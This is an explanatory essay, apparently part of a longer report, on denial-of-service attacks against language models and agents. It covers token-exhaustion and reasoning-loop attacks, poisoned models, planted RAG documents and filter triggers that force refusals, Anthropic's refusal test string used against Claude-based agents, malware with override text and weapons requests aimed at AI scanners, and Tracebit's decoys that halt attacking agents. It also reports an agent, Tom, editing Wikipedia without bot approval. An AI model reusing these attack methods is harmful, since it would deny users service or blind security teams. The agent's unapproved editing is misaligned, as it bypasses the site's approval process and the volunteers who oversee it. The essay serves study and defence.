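A flood of long requests stops doing harm soon after the attacker stops sending them, unless the service has crashed or used up its monthly budget. The planted document keeps causing refusals until someone removes it, without the attacker having to send any requests. But resource attacks can also persist if their cause is stored somewhere. The poisoned version of GPT-4o, for instance, would remain vulnerable until its operator replaced it.

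Rate limits help mainly against attacks that need many requests. ThinkTrap stayed within ten requests a minute, and the attacker in the example could do the same by using three accounts. Limiting the length of answers is more direct, but Li and colleagues found that their server still slowed down with a limit of 256 tokens. Only a limit of 128 kept it stable, and that is too short for most uses. They had more success with a scheduler that gave each request a fixed allowance of tokens and then sent it to the back of the queue. The scheduler kept the service running against a single attacker, but slowed legitimate long tasks and remained vulnerable to several attackers at once.

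None of these limits would stop the planted document from working. The failed requests come from ordinary users at an ordinary rate, and the refusals are far shorter than any sensible length limit.

### High cost without failure, and failure at almost no cost

Resource attacks can be very expensive without the user noticing anything wrong. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use an outside tool controlled by an attacker. The tool makes the agent go through several rounds of long, pointless input before it returns the correct result. Across six models, this multiplied output tokens per task by 66 to 658.

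The largest increase was for Mistral Large, which went from 87 tokens to 57,255, about 658-fold, on a standard set of tool-use tasks. In 78.2% of those tasks, the attack worked and the agent still achieved the user's goal, compared with a normal success rate of 83.8%. The increase was so large partly because Mistral Large normally wrote so little. Llama 3.3 wrote more under attack on another set of tasks, 81,830 tokens, but this was only a 315-fold increase from its normal 260.

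Automated monitors flagged fewer than 3% of these attacks. Some of the monitors looked for unsafe content, which the attacks didn't contain. Other work on the same servers ran at roughly half its normal speed during the attacks. Limits on tokens or tool calls capped usage but usually didn't prevent the attacks, which used up whatever the limits allowed.

These tests used simulated tools. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with real models and real billing. Input tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4, far below the 658-fold increase in the simulation, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because Zhou and colleagues counted output tokens. A normal OpenClaw request already used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, since the agent rereads its instructions and tool descriptions at each step. The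 models also reduced their output by writing short programs to generate the pointless text. Even so, the cost of one request to Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents.

A short text can stop a task with almost no computation. Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) demonstrated both this and the opposite effect in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*. One text of 16 tokens made the model produce its end marker immediately, whatever the conversation had been about. Another text of 64 tokens stretched the average answer from 128 tokens to 6,019. The 16-token text is a behavioural attack if someone plants it in another person's conversation. It gives the server almost no work, and a faster server would only end the conversation sooner.

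### Mixed cases

Endless repetition can be either kind of attack, depending on whether it replaces an answer someone wanted. If an attacker asks the poisoned GPT-4o to repeat a word and it writes 16,384 tokens, nobody has lost an answer they wanted. Any harm comes from the computing time, so this is resource exhaustion. Suppose instead that an attacker builds a model with a hidden trigger and plants the trigger in a staff handbook. An employee who asks about parental leave then gets the same word thousands of times, and more computing power would not get them an answer. This is a behavioural denial-of-service for the employee. If enough employees ask, the long answers may also use up computing capacity that other users need, making the incident a resource-exhaustion attack as well.

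Gao and colleagues also poisoned agents that write code, operate computers or shop online, so that a trigger sent them into a loop or made them repeat the same action. These attacks, like other endless loops, are behavioural until they use up the budget or crowd out other users.

Reasoning loops exhaust computing resources, although they can look behavioural because the attacker changes what the model reasons about. OverThink, an attack that Feiglin and colleagues summarise, plants decoy problems in material that a model retrieves. It made answers 18 times slower on one set of questions and 46 times slower on another. The decoys arrive through ordinary indirect prompt injection, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, the model finishes the decoy and still answers the question correctly. Even if the answer comes too late to be useful, this is resource exhaustion because faster hardware would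 shorten the wait.

One of the OpenClaw tests shows why the attacker's intent matters in telling the two kinds of attack apart. Under the heaviest version of the attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about five times its normal input and cost $1.01 instead of $0.19, and the user still didn't get the expected result. The case counts as resource exhaustion, despite resembling both kinds of attack, because the lost answer was accidental. The attacker described by Dong and colleagues wants the agent to return a correct answer, since a failure might expose the malicious add-on.

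Safety filters also need computing power, so an attacker could try to overload one. The operator would then have to choose between letting requests through unchecked and holding them back.

The hardest case to classify is a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to fill an AI scanner's context. A model can read only a certain amount of text at once, and adding servers doesn't raise that limit. A scanner could get around it by reading the package in sections, which would cost more. A larger budget might therefore solve the problem, which would make the attack closer to resource exhaustion.

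For a scanner that can't do this, the classification depends on what happens next. If it rejects the package as too long, it has failed to process the file, as it might with a damaged one, and the attack is not behavioural. If it cuts off the malicious part and reports that the package is safe, this is an integrity attack, because someone may believe the report and install the code. The attack is a behavioural denial-of-service only if the model reads the text, loses track of its task and gives no usable verdict.

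## Making a model or its safety filter refuse

A safety filter can let a dangerous request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for false positives that an attacker could cause on purpose, rather than the false negatives that people who write jailbreaks look for.

### Harmless requests that a filter blocks

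In Zhang and colleagues' main scenario, a user reaches a language model through a program on their own computer that wraps each request in a template, a few lines of standard wording kept in a configuration file. The attacker can't tamper with the server but adds some words to the template, either through a flaw in the program or by tricking the user into downloading a doctored version. Every request the user then sends includes those words. An attacker with that much access could also crash the program, but Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals are stealthier, and a user who gets them may well blame the company that runs the model.

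The attack succeeds on a request if the filter passes it with the original template and blocks it with the altered one. The attacker wants this to happen for every safe request. Since the filter accepts these requests without the attack, the success rate should equal the net disruption.

An automated search finds the extra words. It starts from a request that the filter reliably blocks, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and swaps and deletes words over many rounds. It keeps versions that the filter still blocks but that are shorter and less like the original. The result is often a meaningless string of 30 or 40 characters. The stronger form of the attack uses the filter's internal parameters, which is realistic for Llama Guard because Meta publishes this family of filters for anyone to download. The weaker form uses only the filter's answers.

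The table gives results for text added to the end of requests of several kinds, including general questions, programming and mathematics.

| Target | What the search could use | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Internal parameters | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answers only | 85.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Answers only | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Answers only | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Text found by attacking Llama Guard 3 | 0.7% |

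GPT-4o resisted the attack much better than Llama Guard 3, even when the search could use only each model's answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models which reason step by step give less attention to meaningless text. They didn't test this, and GPT-4o normally answers without a separate reasoning stage, so the explanation is doubtful. Not all chat models resist the attack. Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training and no separate filter, refused 99.9% of requests when the search could use its parameters.

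Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack. When the added text was at a random place in the request, the first version blocked 53.5% of safe requests and the third blocked 83.5%. Zhang and colleagues think Llama Guard's developers had paid too little attention to false positives. They also conclude that the attack works because of particular alarming words, but their figures support this only for the first version. When they banned a list of toxic words from the added text, the success rate fell from 96.3% to 81.3% on the first version, but only from 98.8% to 97.6% on the third.

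The attack worked best on short requests. The longest request tested had about 3,000 characters. An assistant that adds several retrieved documents to every question can easily exceed that, so the percentages might be lower there. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, but the weakness still existed in 2026, when Cohen's malicious file also relied on text that made a filter block legitimate work.

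Zhang and colleagues also tried to train refusals into a model by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten examples in which it declined a harmless question. It then declined 57.4% of harmless test questions. With 20 examples that tied the refusals to an ordinary polite sentence, which a reader of the template would have no reason to suspect, the figure rose to 77.8% when that sentence was present. GPT-4o was again less affected, at 2.3% without the trigger sentence and 12.5% with it. By contrast, Gao and colleagues needed only one poisoned example to make GPT-4o write to its maximum length every time.

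### One document that blocks one question

An altered template affects only the people who use it, but a document planted in a shared collection can stop answers for everyone whose question retrieves it. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this second kind of attack jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*. Their examples of possible attackers include a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries and an employee who wants to hide customer complaints.

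In the experiments, the attacker can add one document, edit it repeatedly and query the system, but doesn't know which model or search method it uses. The document has two parts. The first repeats the target question word for word so that the search program ranks the document as highly relevant. This worked more than 97% of the time, and the search never retrieved the document for the other test questions. The second part must make the model refuse to answer, even though the other four documents it reads are genuine.

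Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of writing the second part. The first was a plain instruction to ignore the other documents and give a fixed refusal. The second was to ask GPT-4 Turbo for a passage that would lead a model to refuse, though it sometimes declined. The third was an automated search that changed one token at a time and kept whichever version brought the system's answer closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. The search produced gibberish that contained no instruction.

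The researchers tested the method on six small and medium-sized open models, with 100 questions from a collection of 2.6 million Wikipedia documents and 100 from a collection of 8.8 million web documents. Text from the automated search jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system could answer before the attack, depending on the model, the collection and the refusal they were aiming for. One question was how many seasons of the series *Goliath* are on Amazon. Llama 2 had given an answer before the attack, though not necessarily a correct one. With the blocker in place, it replied at length that the documents covered the programme's production and release but not the number of seasons, and apologised for any confusion.

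The plain instruction often did better. On the Wikipedia collection, it made the smaller Llama 2 model claim ignorance on 90% of questions, compared with 60% for the gibberish found by automated search. But the instruction works only on models that obey instructions in documents, and developers were already training models not to. One such training method, StruQ, cut the instruction's success on a Mistral model from 70% to 20%, while the gibberish's success rose from 35% to 50%. Another, SecAlign, held both to 20% or less on all three models tested. Each test used only 20 questions, so small differences mean little, but the StruQ result suggests that planted text can stop a model from answering even if the model ignores every planted instruction.

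Commercial models were harder to jam. Documents made for the small models blocked between 0% and 13% of questions on eight larger ones, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. Shafran and colleagues then ran the search directly against three of the larger models, using ten questions. The search blocked three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions are too few to rank the models, but the results show that the attack can work on larger models too.

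It also had practical weaknesses. Each round of the search tested up to 32 new versions of the blocker on the system, and an average search took 160 rounds, so a single blocker could take about 5,000 questions. An operator who logs questions might notice that many repetitions. Rewording a question could also defeat the blocker. When GPT-4 Turbo rephrased the questions, the system failed to retrieve the blocker for between 2% and 16% of them. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to block questions from the public, but Shafran and colleagues point out that it matters less where a company's software sends the same standard questions every time.

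The paper's broader claim about safety needs some caution. Llama 2, the easiest model to jam, also had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a set of tests for trustworthiness. A model with a strong tendency to refuse would plausibly be easier to push into refusing. But the comparison covers only three models, and rankings on two other safety benchmarks didn't match the jamming results in either direction. The evidence shows that a good safety score doesn't protect a model from jamming, but not that safer models are generally easier to jam.

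Shafran and colleagues consider a refusal stealthier than a false answer, since models often refuse and a refusal contains nothing to fact-check. A user can see that the question went unanswered but has no reason to suspect an attack. Some refusals can also mislead. If a user asks about complaints against a plumber and the assistant replies that it has no information, the user may conclude that nobody has complained. If the plumber planted the document that caused this reply, the attack is also an integrity attack, because it has led the user to believe something false. A refusal on safety grounds wouldn't give that impression.

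### Anthropic's refusal test string

Shafran and colleagues left open whether one document could jam a class of questions rather than just one. Anthropic's refusal test string did this on systems that ran on Claude, without any search for effective wording, because it worked whatever the user had asked.

Anthropic published the string, which produced a refusal on demand, so that developers could test how their applications handled one. Chat programs usually stream an answer, showing the words as the model produces them. From the Claude 4 models onwards, a filter could cut off an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's guide, the application then received the fragment written so far and a refusal marker, but no message to show the user. The developer had to write that message, decide what to do with the fragment and clean up the conversation. Without the string, testing this would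 have meant writing something that broke Anthropic's rules and hoping the filter blocked it in the same way each time.

*The Refusal String Attack* compares the refusal string with the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can test their scanners. The post also notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because people run the EICAR file on their own computers, whereas someone else can leave a refusal string where an agent will find it.

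Anthropic told developers to send the string as their own prompt, but the filter responded to it anywhere in the context. A test setting in a separate field of the request, which only the developer could change, would have prevented the problem. Frichette attributes the problem to the way developers combine untrusted text with their prompts, rather than to a vulnerability in Claude. This seems generous to Anthropic, because an assistant that searches documents or reads web pages has to take in text from other people.

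The string could also stop Claude from answering people who meant no harm, possibly including developers who asked for help with handling refusals. Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, reported that giving Claude a link to the string's documentation page and asking "what is this?" was apparently enough to stop it.

The string was much more damaging than a blocker document, because it stayed in the stored conversation and caused a refusal on every later turn until someone cleared it. Suppose an employee asks an assistant 20 questions in one conversation, and the fifth retrieves a planted document. A blocker like those Shafran and colleagues made should prevent only the fifth answer. The refusal string would prevent that answer and the 15 after it, even if the later questions had nothing to do with the document. An employee who saw an empty box wouldn't know to start a new conversation, and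 a scheduled agent might have nobody watching to start one.

A refusal can matter even when nobody is waiting for an answer. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated audit in which a model reads a submitted document and decides which checks to run on it. If the document contains the string in a footer or a comment, the model stops before choosing any checks, so none run and no evidence is collected. The record can still look like that of a normal run. This is a behavioural denial-of-service because the organisation that ordered the audit has lost a service it was entitled to. If its software then counts the document as passed, the result is also an integrity failure. Olejnik advises recording such a document as "assessment incomplete". Frichette describes a similar use of the string by a customer of a shared system who wants to escape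 its automated rule enforcement.

The string worked only on Claude, which limited the attack. Frichette notes that this also made the string useful for reconnaissance, because an attacker could tell that an application used Claude if it stopped after reading the string.

Frichette doesn't explain how the patch he reported in May 2026 works. The uses described below all came before it.

### Web pages that stopped Claude

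By February 2026, people who wanted to keep AI systems away from their websites had started to share the string. On 13 February, cerement (2026) posted it on a personal site in *of agents and refusals* and remarked that it had circulated a couple of days earlier.

Kyle Kingsbury, a programmer who blogs as Aphyr, put the string on every page of his blog. He was getting a lot of spam written by language models and was looking for ways to reduce it. When he asked Claude what was on one of his pages, the chat program paused the conversation and displayed a notice that Claude's safety filters had flagged it.

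Kingsbury found two limits in his tests. Claude often read a page from a cache shared with other users, even when its output described a download, so he expected to wait a few days for it to receive new versions of his pages. The string also worked only when he marked it up as computer code, and had no effect in an ordinary paragraph or a page header. One of his readers, unaware of this condition, had already tried the string on other websites without success. Kingsbury didn't establish the cause. The tool that converts web pages into text for Claude may have handled code differently from other text, so that the string reached the filter intact only when it was marked up as code.

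Another reader complained that publicity would lead somebody to release a program that removed the string. Kingsbury replied that anyone who wanted to keep the string secret should ask Anthropic to take it out of its documentation.

Kingsbury acted deliberately and Claude had capacity to spare, so whether he carried out a behavioural denial-of-service depends on whether the people who lost Claude's help were entitled to it. He has a good defence, since he owns the blog and doesn't owe anyone a machine-written summary of it. The spam also took up his time. The string was on his own pages, didn't affect people reading them in a browser, and affected Claude only when someone sent it there. A website owner would be within his rights to block all of Claude's requests, and few people would call that an attack.

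But if Kingsbury had only blocked Claude from the page, Claude could have told the user that it was unavailable and continued with their other work. The string stopped the whole conversation. Suppose a student has spent an hour with Claude on an essay about databases and asks it to check a point against one of Kingsbury's posts. Anthropic permits the student to use Claude, and reading a public page with it is an ordinary use. Kingsbury was entitled to keep Claude from reading his page, but that didn't entitle him to stop the rest of the student's conversation.

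The string on the blog therefore meets the definition when it affects readers like this student, but not when it affects a spammer who uses Claude to write junk comments, because that use isn't legitimate. Kingsbury couldn't tell the two apart, and the string would have had no effect on a spammer who used another company's model. The harm to any one reader was small, because a new conversation without the link would work normally.

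### The string on TomWikiAssist's talk page

A few weeks later, a Wikipedia editor aimed the string at Tom, the agent whose sessions kept failing after it fetched a Wikipedia page. Tom's operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer at the financial software company Covexent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), he thought Wikipedia lacked some important material and that Tom could do a decent job of adding it.

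*TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian named after the agent's Wikipedia account, gives the fullest description of the incident. In the first week of March 2026, Tom began editing and creating articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as machine-generated on 6 March, and Tom confirmed that it was an AI agent. An editor then posted the refusal string on the account's talk page, where editors leave messages, and Tom stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

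Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked what the agent had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages, and Tom replied at length the next day, naming its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again. This time it had no effect, and Tom used the talk page to complain about the editors' conduct. Wikipedia then blocked Tom from that page too.

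The accounts disagree about whether the string worked. *The Refusal String Attack* says that it ended every session in which Tom's scheduled program fetched the page. But in *The Interrogation*, another post on the same blog, clawtom says of the string, "Doesn't affect my responses". Gizmodo reports that it "didn't work". Barrientos, in *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia*, calls the attempt "failed" but also says that it "temporarily shut him down".

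The Wikipedian's timeline resolves most of this by showing that there were two attempts. The editor whom Tom had accused of misconduct searched the public record of changes to the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had altered the code between the two attempts. *The Refusal String Attack* also mentions this repair. The first attempt therefore worked and the second failed. Gizmodo's report and the claim in *The Interrogation* fit only the second attempt. The claim was true by then, but it leaves out the agent's earlier failures.

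Tom's silence after the first attempt is weak evidence by itself that the attempt worked, because another editor blocked the account at about the same time. The code change is better supported, because the editor and the agent's blog agree about it despite being on opposite sides of the dispute. Only the blog reports the twelve hours of debugging. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that Tom write about Wikipedia, so the blog posts are best read as the operator's side of the story.

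The blog gives a plausible reason for the delay. The sessions ended without an ordinary error, and the first clue was a set of usage-policy violations in the logs. These suggested that Tom was doing something forbidden, which misdirected the search for the cause.

### Whether Tom's operator was entitled to the service

The person who posted the string made their intent clear by writing in an accompanying comment that it was time to test the Claude "killswitch", according to *The Refusal String Attack*. It is less clear whether Jacobs had a legitimate service to lose.

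The editors have a strong case as far as Wikipedia is concerned, because Tom broke its existing rules. Bots need approval before they edit there, and Tom had none. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent later admitted it disliked the slow approval process. Wikipedia also already prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. The wider ban on AI-generated article text came later in March, so it did not apply to the first attempt. On the agent's own blog, clawtom called the block fair.

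The editors also had some reason to act quickly. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the wider ban, told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent can run all day and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor. Volunteers have to check that work by hand. In their view, the string stopped an unauthorised machine from using a site they maintain, and Jacobs could have avoided it by asking for approval first.

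Jacobs called the block an overreaction and also objected to the use of the string. His best argument is that Wikipedia has authority only over what his agent did on Wikipedia. A block only stops an account from editing there, but the string stopped the agent itself. Sessions still failed after Jacobs removed the Wikipedia task, so at least some of the lost sessions were not meant to edit Wikipedia. The blog doesn't describe what they were for, but an operator is entitled to run his own agent on tasks that break nobody's rules.

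An editor who posts what they call a kill switch means to stop the agent altogether, not just its next edit. The editor may not have expected the failures to continue after the agent left Wikipedia, but that intent makes it harder to call the damage accidental, as it would be if a company's decoy for intruders also stopped its own staff's assistant.

Tom's unapproved editing was not a legitimate use, so its loss in the first attempt doesn't count as denial of service. By the blog's account, the attempt also affected later sessions that do count, which makes the incident a small behavioural denial-of-service against one operator. This classification is not a judgement of the editor, who had a real problem to deal with and had no way of knowing what else the agent did. However, an account block was the more precise tool, and Wikipedia used one soon afterwards.

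The case for using the string was much weaker the second time, because the block had already stopped Tom's edits to articles. The agent was answering an editor's question on the one page still open to it. The editors did have a new reason for concern, because Tom had just published the name of a supposed operator, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing people's identities. But an administrator could close the talk page to the account, and later did. Had the string worked again, it would have cut off the agent's reply and any other work in the same session. This was an attempted behavioural denial-of-service, and it failed because Jacobs had already changed the code.

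## Forced refusals in hacking: malware and decoys

The editor who stopped Tom used a string that Anthropic had published for testing. Malware authors try to get the same result with ordinary sentences about a subject that AI companies forbid, such as building weapons. They put the sentences in a file that a security team's AI system is likely to examine. If the safety filter reacts to the subject, or the model declines, the system stops before it finishes checking the file. Defenders have begun to use the same method against hackers by leaving forbidden text where an intruder's AI agent will read it.

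### Malware written for an AI reader

Hackers often scramble malicious code so that people and scanning programs can't easily tell what it does. Language models are good at reading scrambled code and explaining it in plain English. As Cohen notes, many software teams now have a model check suspicious packages before trusting them, and malware authors have started to write code with these models in mind too.

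In an early case, a malware author tried to get a false verdict from AI models instead of a refusal. Check Point's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program that someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, a public service for checking files, in early June 2025. The author named the program Skynet and included a passage telling any AI model to forget its instructions and reply that it had detected no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the passage and continued the analysis. The program looked half-finished, since it printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, and Check Point could only guess at the author's motive. If the passage had worked, this would have been an integrity attack, because the security team would have believed a false report.

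A year later, malware authors were trying to prevent a report altogether. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* covers a wave of malicious packages that the security company found in June 2026 on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Some were infected versions of real tools for biological research, and others had names that differed from those of popular packages by one or two letters. The packages steal passwords, cloud keys and the tokens that developers use to publish software. Attackers can use the stolen tokens to publish more infected packages. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that Socket first found 37 infected files from 19 packages, and soon added another 23.

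The data-stealing program in these packages is a JavaScript file that opens with a long comment, which the computer skips when it runs the code. The comment contains fake system instructions and text that breaks AI companies' rules. Schneier (2026) reports in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that this text is about nuclear and biological weapons. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hades malware campaign now tricks AI bots*, the comment first claims that the model is running without safety guidelines and then requests weapons designs. The malware author presumably has no use for the designs. A model that refuses the request gives no verdict on the code, and if it tried to fulfil the request, it would write about weapons instead of examining the file.

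Socket writes that the comment can cause a carelessly built scanner to refuse, confuse its model or lead it to classify the file too early. It expects conventional detection to work as before, including rules that match known malicious code and tools that monitor running programs. Socket also reported an npm package that combined text meant to trigger a safety filter with the context-filling trick described earlier. The attackers seem to be trying several methods at once. ESET, a Slovak security company, notes that StepSecurity found another passage in the broader Hades campaign that told models to report the package as clean, much as Skynet's author had done.

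Government-aligned hackers have also tried this. At the end of August, Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reported that ESET had found a similar comment in a script belonging to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that typically targets transport and energy. The comment contained a short request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. The script downloads MATCHBOIL, which only this group uses and which installs further malware. ESET later wrote that UAC-0099 had used the script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The group breaks into networks and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

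ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected an AI system among its target's defences. This is plausible because the group's malware had also checked for conventional analysis tools in other recent attacks. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the hackers may have thought an AI scanner was only a possibility.

### JFrog's test of one file

Cohen, of the software company JFrog, tested whether such text stops a model. His file came from the Shai-Hulud family of malware, to which the Hades packages also belong. It opened with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems, followed by a large block of scrambled code that would run as soon as anyone installed the package. Cohen thinks the malware's author put the text first because some scanners and agents read a file in order and would stop before reaching the code.

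He gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them: through the companies' chatbots, the programming interface (API) that other software uses, the coding agent Claude Code, and Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every mode. Gemini's filter blocked it over the API but not in the chatbot, where Gemini identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen all read the whole file and pointed out both the planted text and the scrambled code.

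An automated scanner would use Gemini's API, so a security team that first tried the file in the Gemini chatbot could wrongly conclude that its scanner was safe.

Cohen concludes that the results depended almost entirely on whether a filter stood in front of the model, not on how capable the model was. Gemini's results support this, since it succeeded or failed depending on the route. ChatGPT's result fits his conclusion less well, because OpenAI filters its chatbot too, and its filter evidently let this text through. A safer conclusion is that the results depended on how each company's filter treated this particular text. Cohen doesn't give the model versions or say how many times he tried each one, so the test can't show how often a given scanner would fail. He expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters.

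### Why an unanswered scan is dangerous

A person who asks a chatbot about a file and gets a refusal knows that the question is still open, but software may treat the refusal as a clean result. Suppose a company's program sends every new package to a model, asks for a list of problems, and installs the package if the list is empty. If the scan is blocked, the program gets no list. But the refusal arrives with the code for a successful request, so a carelessly written program may treat the missing list as an empty one and install the package. Cohen warns of scanners that make this mistake.

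The malware author then gets a clean verdict without persuading the model to give one. Skynet's author tried to change the judgement of two capable models and failed. An author who wants a refusal does not need to do this, since in Cohen's blocked cases the models had already noticed the suspicious code. If the program then approves the package, the company suffers an integrity failure as well as a denial of service, as with the audit in Olejnik's example.

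None of these sources documents malware getting through this way. Socket describes what can happen in weak scanners, Tom's Hardware what might happen, and ESET what the hackers were trying to do. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports don't name any model or product that GuardBreaker got past. JFrog's test comes closest, because real filters stopped real analyses, but Cohen submitted the file himself and doesn't describe a working scanner approving it afterward.

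Socket's report includes its own AI scanner's analysis of one malicious package, langchain-core-mcp. That package came without the JavaScript file that contains the planted text, so the analysis is not evidence that the scanner withstood the text.

The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because a successful evasion would leave the package marked as clean and nobody would have much reason to check it again. The published reports come from companies that caught the malware. Still, the danger is narrower than some headlines suggest, because the victim would have to rely on a model alone, use one whose filter reacts to the text, and count a refusal as a pass. Cohen's file also had other suspicious features that a scanner could detect without AI. For example, it ran a program on installation, although the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe other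 code and don't need to run anything.

### Decoys that stop an intruder's agent

Companies often leave fake passwords or files in their networks as canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when anyone touches them. Ordinary staff have no reason to open one, so an alarm probably means an intruder. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes an earlier test by Tracebit, a security company that sells canaries, in which the best AI agents took a critical action within 14 minutes, on average, of entering a cloud account. The canaries gave defenders a head start of about eight minutes, which is very little time to notice, understand and contain an attack.

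Tracebit therefore tried to make a canary that would both report the agent and stop it. It filled a decoy with text designed to trigger a model's safeguards, and called this a context bomb. The company credits the idea to malware authors, citing Check Point's and Socket's findings, and believes it was the first to use such text for defence. The wider idea of planting text for hostile agents is older. Prototypes from 2024 hid instructions for attackers' agents in fake file servers and web applications.

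For *Context Bombs* (July 2026), Tracebit built a mock corporate account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. The account held about 300 resources, and mistakes in its settings opened ten routes of attack. Each AI agent started with a login that had very few permissions. Its instructions were to act as an authorised tester, explore everything, achieve as much as it could without destroying anything, and avoid notice. Some runs used a clean account. In the others, Tracebit added one decoy, a stored secret containing a context bomb, without telling the agents.

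A passage that makes a model refuse when it is the whole prompt mostly fails in the middle of an attack, because the agent's context by then holds tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit tested many candidate passages on agents doing routine work in a smaller mock account and discarded most of them. It largely avoided text about hacking, since an agent that has reached the decoy has already shown that it will hack.

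The most effective subject depended on the model. Text on sensitive biological topics stopped Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text on subjects politically sensitive in China worked best on three Chinese models, which Tracebit used through Chinese providers. A model that tolerates one forbidden subject may still stop at another. In Cohen's test, DeepSeek read a file full of weapons text without stopping, but political text stopped a DeepSeek model in most of Tracebit's runs.

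The table gives averages for all five models over 152 runs.

| What the agent achieved | Clean account | Account with one context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Full administrator access | 57% of runs | 5% of runs |
| Administrator access and a lasting way back in | 36% of runs | 1% of runs |
| At least one of the ten attacks | 91% of runs | 15% of runs |
| Attacks completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

The net disruption to administrator access is 52 percentage points, or about nine tenths of the runs that would normally have succeeded. Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, gained administrator access in 93% of clean runs and in none with a context bomb. GLM 5.2's rate fell from 64% to 6%. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* reports that Gemini achieved the complete takeover in 60% of clean runs and never with a context bomb. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected,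 but the share of its runs with at least one successful attack still fell from 80% to 22%.

The decoy disrupted the more serious attacks most. An agent might complete one or two minor attacks before finding the decoy, but taking over the account nearly always involved enough exploration to find it. Every run that completed an attack in the account with the decoy also set off the alarm.

The effect is large, but the figures for individual models are less precise than they look. If Tracebit divided the 152 runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each kind of account. With no successes in 15 attempts, Opus could still have a true success rate of up to about 20%.

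There was also no comparison with an ordinary decoy. The clean account contained no canaries, so some of the effect could have come from the presence of a decoy, whatever its text. Cox reports that in the earlier test, agents were less likely to reach the worst outcomes if warned about possible deception. An agent that recognised a canary might likewise have become more cautious.

According to The Indian Express' *What is context bombing*, Tracebit's chief executive, Andy Smith, told Wired that agents keep refusing once the text is in their context. The refusal test string caused the same persistent refusal, but here it helps the defender. A human attacker who notices can start a new session and tell the agent to avoid that secret, so the text may only delay the attack.

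Tracebit's July tests included no OpenAI models. Anthropic had exempted Tracebit from its cyber filter for Opus only, and the filters on Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, prevented any test of it. Tracebit also had no results for "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove their tendency to refuse. This is the most important gap, because a criminal who plans to hack with AI has a good reason to choose one. The results for Chinese models also may not apply to copies that attackers run themselves. In Tracebit's example of a DeepSeek run, the session ends when DeepSeek's own service returns an error message about risky content. A downloaded copy wouldn't pass through that service, though the model might still refuse because of its training.

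The company has a commercial interest in these results and has since added optional context bombs to its canaries. It acknowledges that they won't stop every attacker and that hackers will adapt.

### Traps that mislead an agent or waste its time

In October 2026, Tracebit widened the term "context bomb" to cover traps that affect an agent's decisions without making it refuse. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 assessments, each limited to two hours, of seven models in an AWS account. Tracebit tested nine techniques separately and together, with about ten runs per model in each arrangement.

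None of the nine context bombs listed in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* is a refusal trigger. They include encrypted files that take work to crack, a slow service that keeps the agent waiting, and a fake security report. Tracebit also excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a block by the provider, rather than counting them as successful defences. The October results share a name with the July results but therefore add no evidence that forbidden text stops agents. The new study included two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Cyber, but did not show how either would respond to a refusal trigger.

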